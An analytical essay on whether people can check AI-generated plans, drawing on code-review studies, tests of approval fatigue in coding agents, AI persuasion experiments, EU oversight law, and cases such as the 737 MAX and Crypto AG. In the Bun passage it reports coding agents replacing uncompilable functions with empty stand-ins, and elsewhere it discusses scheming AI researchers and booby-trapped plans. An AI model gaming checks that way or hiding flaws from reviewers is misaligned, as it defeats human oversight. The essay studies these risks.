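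No aliens have made this offer, so the concession does not provide a pivotal act. It does show that when Yudkowsky denies that people could check a pivotal output, he is partly making a claim about which outputs would be useful enough. Ngo had hoped for an AI that would help solve alignment, and Yudkowsky did not think this had much in common with producing a machine-readable proof.

Protein designs are easy to check because a laboratory can make a thousand candidates, measure how well each one sticks to its target, and throw away those that fail. Finding a good candidate by thought alone might take years. Christiano appeals to this kind of experience in research and development, and much of the refrigerant company's work is similar. However, the assay doesn't measure what the protein will do in a patient's liver, so drug companies still need years of trials.

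Engineers check a bridge design before it is built by recalculating the forces on each part, which takes much less work than designing the bridge. They rely on a long list of loads that earlier failures have taught them to consider. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the way it could twist a light, flexible deck. Checkers who used the same list of loads would have approved the design. Their checks are more reliable for familiar bridges, but an AI system would be most valuable for unfamiliar ones.

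An economic policy may be harder to check than to write. Anyone can propose a new tax in a sentence, but economists often cannot run a controlled experiment to see what would have happened without the tax. Finding a *good* policy is harder than writing one down, but only because it requires checking too. Reviewers can learn something from a trial in a few towns, but a two-year trial will not show how people adapt over twenty years.

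Researchers can score some alignment work. In August 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to reduce ten failures in language models, such as flattering users or obeying instructions hidden in a document, and gave each failure its own metric and test procedure. But a score on today's models does not establish how a much more capable system would behave if it could really seize control, and nobody can safely run that test. Carlsmith does not think the missing test is decisive, because people often predict behaviour they have never observed. He would confidently hand a friend a butcher's knife, for example, without first testing what the friend does with one. But that confidence draws on a lifetime among people, and nobody has that much experience with superintelligences.

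In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) criticise a plan in which developers confirm that their AI researchers are not scheming, use them to make the safety case for each new generation, and eventually hand over most of the research to them. They argue that even honest AI researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because much of the work consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so errors would go unnoticed. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on fallible judgement and may allow no second attempt.

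Christiano concedes part of this in the post where he calls verification easy. He agrees that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so experience will not force them to solve it in time. He also expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning rather than feedback for some of the highest-level questions. His general claim is therefore safest for proofs, measurable components and familiar engineering, while Yudkowsky's denial is most convincing for unfamiliar, large-scale plans that nobody can test first.

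Many ambitious plans have some parts that people can check and some that they cannot, and Wentworth points out that one necessary property that people cannot verify is enough to stop them from verifying the plan. A plan to end a war might contain a map, a budget and a draft treaty, all of which officials could check in a few weeks. It would also contain a prediction of what the other side's generals will do after signing, which no official could check in time. If that prediction were wrong, the plan could fail even if the other parts were sound.

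## How well do people check AI proposals now?

A plan that is easy to check is no safer if nobody checks it properly. Most measurements of review come from software, where programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request. Colleagues can comment on it and approve it before someone merges it into the product, and the system that stores the code records each step. Much of the other evidence comes from medicine. Reviewers miss bad proposals because they are short of time, don't know enough to see the fault, or have little reason to look for one. Hiring more reviewers helps if time is short, but not if none of them would recognise the fault.

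### More proposals than people can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control.

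At one company, the number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. A more cautious estimate is that AI accounted for an increase of about one and a half times. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

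| Type of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers would have needed far more time to read everything as closely as before. Someone who approved a change without comment may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

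The company's usual measures of quality changed little. Engineers merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% at the end, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly.

A flat merge rate is very weak evidence about whether review works. Suppose again that 1% of changes are harmful and that reviewers approve 90% of the harmless ones. If they approve 10% of the harmful ones, they merge 89.2% of all changes. If they approve 90% of the harmful ones, they merge 90%. Review is worthless in the second case because reviewers approve harmful and harmless changes at the same rate, but the merge rate is less than one percentage point higher.

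Reverts are better evidence, because engineers usually revert a change after something has gone wrong. If lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product within days, reverts would probably have risen. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes more often than other changes, and found no clear sign that they did. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower harm, such as hidden defects and code that is harder to maintain. Engineers would not revert changes over such problems until they noticed them.

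The flat revert rate also has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people stopped catching, the AI-written code may have had fewer faults, or the human comments may never have prevented many reverts. Which explanation is right matters to a company deciding how many reviewers to keep.

The amount of review varies a great deal in open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people with little standing in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

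*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code at 224 organisations. Reviewers looked at about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI helped write it.

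When people do review AI-written code, they seem to find the work harder. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. At the software company, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

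### A million lines and one engineer

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, his team's program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

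The result added just over a million lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read many parts of the old and new versions side by side, but relied mainly on other checks.

The most important safeguard was an existing set of tests with more than a million individual checks. Bun's developers had written them in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Two AI reviewers also examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that had written it. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and when a fault kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. For example, when he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject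 such workarounds. Before merging the new version, he made sure that the tests were really running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before and then broke, and says the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released Claude Code program, which suggests that the translation was already running on millions of machines. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and his count includes only the regressions that somebody noticed.

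Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One line of the Zig version updated a list and checked the result in the same step. Rust leaves the matching line out of release builds, so the update never happened. Someone comparing the two versions line by line would have seen a match, and the fault did not appear in debug builds.

The translation was unusually well suited to checking without reading the code. The old program defined the right behaviour, so the developers started with something close to a complete specification. A refrigerant committee has no comparable reference, because a new fluid isn't supposed to reproduce every effect of an old one.

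### Approving without looking

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are harmless and should be approved, so that figure alone proves little. To find out how people respond to harmful requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

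Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

These figures give rough estimates of *a* and *b*, the shares of harmful and harmless proposals that reviewers approve. The testers' *a* was about 86%. If *b* is 97%, as the approval rate among ordinary users suggests, and 1% of commands are dangerous, then about 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous. The testers' review removed only about a tenth of the danger, whereas the good reviewers in the earlier invented example removed almost nine tenths.

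The testers probably knew enough to reject the command. They were professionals, the command was clearly dangerous, and they would not have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like in one afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". Incentives probably contribute, since refusing a request interrupts the work while approving it has no immediate downside. Many users remove the interruption altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

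Real developers might do better than the testers, who were working on code that was not theirs and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

Users treat whole plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan comes before the work starts, when it is easy to change, and there is usually only one to read instead of fifty small requests. This is encouraging for plan-only systems, but users may reject a plan because it isn't what they had in mind. Anthropic did not report a test with dangerous plans, so the figure does not show how many dangerous plans users would catch.

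The difference between plans and permission requests fits the results of five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises. People engaged more with an AI's answers when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. So someone who accepts an answer without checking may be making a reasonable choice about their own effort, even though it is bad for whoever depends on the answer. The software company's target also gave reviewers less reason to check, because it counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for stopping one.

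### Advice that reviewers cannot judge

In medicine, wrong advice can mislead people who would have done well without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

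Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. They might do better in a hospital, since the experimenters simulated the AI and planted its errors. Knowledge explains the difference between the groups better than time does, because everybody had the same task.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports similar results from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Other studies it cites found that junior doctors and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and that people deferred to the AI more as its answers became harder to check. Showing people the AI's reasons did not reliably help and sometimes increased their trust in a wrong answer.

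This tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomised trial also showed significant automation bias when using a leading language model, even when the model was wrong.

Doctors do not always defer to AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well by itself, so some physicians must have failed to use good advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a test of a chatbot that assisted real medical consultations. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying its assessments, but could not reliably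 tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that setting, but the comparison did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

Professional data analysts also check selectively. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 analysts who reviewed AI-generated analyses. They first asked what the tool had done. When something looked wrong, they asked whether the result made sense. A refrigerant committee that worked this way would give the least attention to a fluid with no obvious problem, such as Freon in 1930.

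The same paper cites experiments in which people relied on the AI less when they had to work on the problem before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. The committee could similarly list every harm it can think of before opening the proposal, so that the proposal does not determine which questions members ask. The list would still miss any harm that no member could have thought of.

### Being talked into it

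A plan-only system might also argue for its plan. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a position on a British political issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. After coaching with the same AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

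The gap between the AI and the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Before that, its replies had averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and it had answered almost immediately. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with bad aims might influence the people auditing it, but they did not test this. Their participants were members of the public giving opinions, mostly on questions with no measurable correct answer. They were more like a committee judging a strategy to end a war than one that can test whether a fluid burns.

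Limiting the system to short written answers and letting reviewers take their time might reduce its influence, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who had moved opinions by nearly 10 points. It also matters whether the AI is meant to persuade. The researchers told theirs to, but a system that reported the case against its plan as fully as the case for it could help reviewers instead.

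### Laws that require a human reviewer

Governments were requiring people to oversee algorithms before most of these measurements were made. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some emphasised that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies required. He also thought the policies made matters worse by letting agencies justify flawed algorithms with human oversight that did not work, and then blame staff when something went wrong.

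Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight would work, and give the public a say before going ahead. He did not propose simply removing the human. Most of his evidence came from older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Anthropic's test with a planted command is the kind of evidence he had in mind, and few organisations have published anything like it for their own reviewers.

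The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers public and private bodies. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

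These rules address reviewers' knowledge more directly than their time or incentives. Neither article limits how many cases one person may review or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Being aware of automation bias may help reviewers, but they can still miss wrong answers.

When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. How much a second check helps depends on how reliable the checkers are. If two of Anthropic's testers had to approve every command, and their mistakes were independent, about 75% of the dangerous commands would still get through, compared with 86% for one tester. Two people who each missed 10%, also independently, would together miss 1%.

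The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Designing a refrigerant is not on the list of sensitive areas, so Article 14 would probably not require the company to have a committee.

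## What happened when institutions carried out designs they could not audit?

Long before AI, reviewers had to approve designs they could not fully check. Regulators certify flight software, investors buy securities they cannot price, governments buy cipher machines, and doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody can explain. When such a design fails badly, an official inquiry sometimes finds out who made it, what the reviewers saw and why they approved it.

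### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had approved the MAX only in March 2017. On both flights a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down in response.

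Boeing's engineers added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall, the point where the wings stop producing enough lift. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS could at first move the stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing let it act at low speed too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two sensors measured the angle of the plane's nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had built a more cautious version for an air force tanker. That version had at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

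FAA engineers could have understood all this, but nobody showed it to them in one place. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose own employees checked the work on the FAA's behalf as "authorised representatives". In 2013 a group of Boeing staff had agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system. According to their minutes, they were concerned that calling it a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives approved this. About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version in 2016, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

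Boeing also had a test result that, as far as the committee could find, the FAA never received. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could set MCAS off, and in June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either flight. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

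Boeing had commercial reasons not to look harder. It was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing disputes part of it, saying that it told the FAA several times about the wider range of speeds and that FAA staff watched the new version in test flights. Both accounts could be true if the FAA received the information but no one there put it together.

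The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The panel did not think delegating certification work to the manufacturer was unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely involved. But it warned that as systems become more complex, a plane can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

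After the first crash, the FAA predicted that if nobody fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life. Its analysts reached that figure even though they assumed that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly when the software misfired. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

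The assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail was probably far too optimistic. Accident investigators in the United States examined three flights on which MCAS had misfired. Two crashed, and the third, the Lion Air plane's flight before its crash, landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. If each crew had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about one in 3,400. Three flights are a very small sample, but they were the best evidence anyone had about real crews.

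The crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the search for the first plane. The grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA appointed an independent team of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate the new design. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) presents the team's work. The MAX returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020. That same winter, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS.

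### Triple-A mortgage securities

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the highest. In the 2000s American banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, divided into layers called tranches. If some borrowers stopped paying, the owners of the bottom tranche lost money first, so the top tranche could be fairly safe even if many of the loans were not.

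The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks bundled those from many pools into a new product, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches as well. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, explained that the CDO created new demand for the lower tranches. Rating agencies gave much of each CDO a triple-A rating.

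The right rating for the top tranche of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) depended on how likely the underlying bonds were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds ten bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.1%. If all ten bonds fail or survive together, the chance is 5%, roughly 50 times higher. An analyst could check every sum in the model and still get the rating badly wrong by assuming that falls in house prices in Florida and Nevada were largely unrelated.

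The banks designed the securities, and the rating agencies reviewed them for investors, most of whom saw little more than the letters AAA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agency Moody's had no model specifically for subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) until late 2006, when it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. The models relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen. Foreign investors wanted debt that was almost as safe as American government bonds but paid slightly more. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the commission that this demand gave banks an irresistible opportunity to manufacture such debt.

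The banks also paid the agencies for the ratings, and could take their business elsewhere. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin, chair of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said the three largest agencies had doubled their yearly revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. His panel concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis for the money. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that a year later the panel released documents in which staff at Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) had warned about the mortgage market.

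There is also a more innocent explanation. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), Moody's chief credit officer for such products told the commission that early in 2007 the company had believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection against losses. He had an interest in saying so, but many investors with their own money at stake believed the same thing. When a firm makes more money from optimistic results, its model can remain too optimistic without anyone lying, because people check welcome answers less carefully than unwelcome ones.

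Borrowers began to default in large numbers in 2006, and in July 2007 the agencies started lowering ratings by the hundred. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's had rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs since 2000, according to the staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, so the losses spread to banks and pension funds around the world. The Senate subcommittee thought the sudden downgrades might have done more than any other single event to set off the financial crisis.

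Much less changed than after the MAX crashes. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act authorised tighter supervision of the rating agencies, but banks still paid for the ratings of their own products. In later settlements with American authorities, S&P paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's about $860 million. The combined amount is less than five months of what the three largest agencies earned in 2007.

### Crypto AG

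Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service bought the company through a Liechtenstein foundation that hid their ownership. They then made sure that many customers received machines with encryption weak enough for American and German codebreakers to break.

The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland revealed this in February 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories. Agencies may exaggerate their success in such histories. But in November 2020 the Control Delegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, published its own inquiry, which confirmed the main points.

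A government that bought the cipher machines could type a message into one and read it on another. This showed that the machines worked, but not that nobody else could read the message. To confirm that, the buyer would have had to rule out everything an outsider might try, which is as hard as confirming that a new refrigerant does no harm. Only a country with excellent codebreakers could have tested the machines properly, and such countries usually built their own.

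Most buyers could not audit the machines, so they judged the seller. Crypto AG was an old firm with a good name in a neutral country, and its salespeople recommended the machines sincerely because almost none of them knew who owned the company. Carlsmith's process-focused evaluation, in which people judge a piece of work by what produced it, failed here because the owners had chosen a company that would pass it.

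A few people noticed. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Iran arrested one of the salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing. His story and several newspaper investigations led some countries to cancel their contracts in the 1990s. According to the CIA's history, Iran did not cancel and soon resumed buying from the company. The German service sold its share in 1993 because it feared exposure, while the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

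Nobody can calculate the total harm to the customers, who lost secrets for decades without seeing any damage. The American and German governments considered the operation a great success, and some of their citizens would agree. The Control Delegation found that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993 and later benefited from it, but had not told its ministers. One reviewer had therefore discovered the flaw but kept quiet because that was more useful to it. By the time of the inquiry the company no longer existed, and the main consequences were political embarrassment and a suspension of export licences for one of its successors.

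### Medicines that nobody can explain

Doctors have given lithium to people with mania since the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported good results in 1949, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for this use in 1970. Scientists still do not know exactly how it works. The same is true of general anaesthetics, which surgeons have used since the 1840s.

Regulators can approve such drugs because a randomised trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. Researchers assign patients by chance to receive the drug or a placebo, so that the two groups differ on average only in what they receive. If far more patients recover in one group than chance would produce, the drug caused the difference. This test works the same way whether the drug came from a chemist, an accident or a computer.

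This system grew partly out of the thalidomide disaster. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and promoted it as unusually safe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it. She had no theory of how it might harm anyone, but she thought the applicant had not shown that it was safe. She kept asking for evidence as the applicant kept reapplying. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children were born with them. A 1962 law required companies to prove in controlled trials that new drugs worked.

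In 1998 the same agency approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, although scientists did not learn how it damages a foetus until 2010. The reviewers already knew that it caused this damage, so they could make strict measures to prevent pregnancy a condition of approval without understanding the mechanism.

Trials can reveal only the harms that appear in their participants during the study. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, then tested whether it also prevented growths in the bowel, giving it or a placebo to 2,586 people for up to three years. In the Vioxx group 46 people had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 in the placebo group, and the difference only became clear after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion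 to settle lawsuits. In 2007 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to demand further studies of drugs already on sale.

Scientists understood the mechanism of the drug Vioxx quite well. Some had suspected from it that the drug might promote blood clots, but it took a trial to settle the question. So an explanation helps reviewers decide what to test for, but it is a poor substitute for the test.

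### Mistakes, interests and hidden aims

A reviewer who receives a flawed design often cannot tell whether its author made an honest mistake, had a reason to ignore the flaw or intended it. Even with 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, the House committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone about MCAS or had only shown poor judgement. The cases differ in how long the flaws stayed hidden.

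| Design | What its makers wanted | Time before outsiders found the flaw | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | A plane that needed little new pilot training | 17 months | A crash |
| Triple-A securities of 2006 | High ratings and quick sales | About a year | Borrowers who stopped paying |
| Thalidomide | A popular sedative | 4 years | Doctors who saw unusual birth defects |
| Vioxx | A popular painkiller | 5 years | A longer trial |
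| Crypto AG's machines | To read the customers' messages | 50 years in full, with rumours after about 20 | Leaked histories |

Freon's harm stayed hidden for 44 years even though its designers had no hidden aims. Flaws seem to come out quickly when they hurt identifiable people soon after they use the product. Freon's harm was slow and spread over the whole planet, while the owners of Crypto AG chose harm that the victims would not feel. A designer with hidden aims can deliberately choose harm that is hard to notice, whereas an honest designer causes it only by accident.

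The cases also call for different remedies. The best protection against honest mistakes is another expert who starts from different assumptions. Someone at the rating agencies could have found the weakness, without distrusting anyone, by asking what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once. An honest designer will also answer such questions. Boeing's engineers had the ten-second result in their files, and the FAA might have obtained it by asking for every simulator test in which a pilot had failed.

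A conflict of interest makes advice less reliable, but it leaves evidence that a reviewer can look for. Anyone could see who paid the rating agencies. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised representatives, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. A reviewer who knows about the conflict can give the advice less weight or change who pays for it, as Congress could have done with the ratings.

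Questioning a designer who has hidden aims is of little use. If Iran had asked Crypto AG's salespeople whether the machines were safe, they would have sincerely said yes. The buyers could protect themselves only by having experts the company had not chosen test the machines, or by building their own. Byrnes fears the same situation with a plan that is secretly a booby trap. The Crypto AG case is a precedent for deliberate flaws surviving review for decades, but people planned it and a government paid for it, so it is not evidence of how likely an AI system is to develop such aims.

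### Why trust without an audit often works

Inquiries investigate failures, so they are a poor guide to how often unaudited designs fail. It is better to count all the designs, including the ones that worked. Nicholas Downing and colleagues did this in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017 for the 222 new medicines that the Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a typical follow-up of almost 12 years, 71 of them, about a third, turned out to have a safety problem serious enough for a new official warning or a withdrawal. Companies withdrew only three. Regulators had therefore missed something about many of the drugs, but nearly all remained worth using once doctors knew about the problems.

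Civil aviation has done even better. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over the five years it considered. Almost no passenger could explain how a jet engine works, and no single engineer understands a whole airliner.

People can rely on these designs mainly because other people are watching for failures. A crash or a cluster of heart attacks leads to an investigation, and the investigators usually have the wreckage or the patients' records. The designers risk lawsuits, lost sales or prison. Rivals and researchers also have reasons to find faults. A competing drug company would gain if doctors stopped prescribing Vioxx, and an academic would make a name by proving a famous drug dangerous.

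Repetition also matters. Each of an airliner's thousands of flights is a small test, and most failures are small enough for everyone else to survive and learn from. Insurers can price the remaining risk only because similar planes have flown before. The triple-A securities lacked this protection because investors had bought the same assumption about house prices in thousands of different securities. When the assumption proved wrong, the securities failed together, rather than in small failures that investors could survive and learn from.

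Finally, the designers were about as capable as the people checking them. If the FAA had given one good engineer a full description of MCAS, that engineer could probably have seen the danger in a day or two. Someone inside Boeing did see it. In this sense, the FAA could have audited the MAX but did not. The governments that bought from Crypto AG came closer to lacking the ability to check the design, and their record is by far the worst of the four.

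### How far the comparison reaches to AI

The old protections would still be available for much of what companies want from a plan-only system. If an AI system designed a new refrigerant, the company could have an independent laboratory test it, sell it in one region first and pay for any damage. If the system designed a drug, regulators would be no worse off than they are with lithium, which nobody designed to treat mania, as long as the system did not influence how researchers ran the trial.

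In some ways an AI system is easier to check than a firm. A reviewer can give the same system the same problem a thousand times, or tell it that a rival's design is its own and see whether its advice changes, which nobody could do with Boeing's engineers. Reviewers can also get a second design from a different developer's system in minutes, while a second team of aircraft designers would take years and cost billions.

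But the protections depend on conditions that AI could weaken. A court can fine the company that sells or uses a system, and the company can then improve it, but the system has no savings or career to lose. Also, no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little protection in the cases that most worry Yudkowsky.

Rival experts help less if they make the same mistakes. Different language models learn from much of the same text and may overlook the same danger, just as ten mortgage bonds can fail together when house prices fall. A company that uses one of a developer's models to check another is also in a similar position to the FAA when it relied on Boeing's authorised representatives. The second model may be competent and honest, but someone should test whether it reports problems that reflect badly on its developer.

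People cannot run repeated or controlled trials of a plan they can carry out only once, such as a strategy to end a war. Governments have always faced this problem with generals' strategies, but they could usually compare those strategies with the advice of other people of similar ability. A foreign ministry would lose that option if an AI were far better at strategy than any of its advisers.

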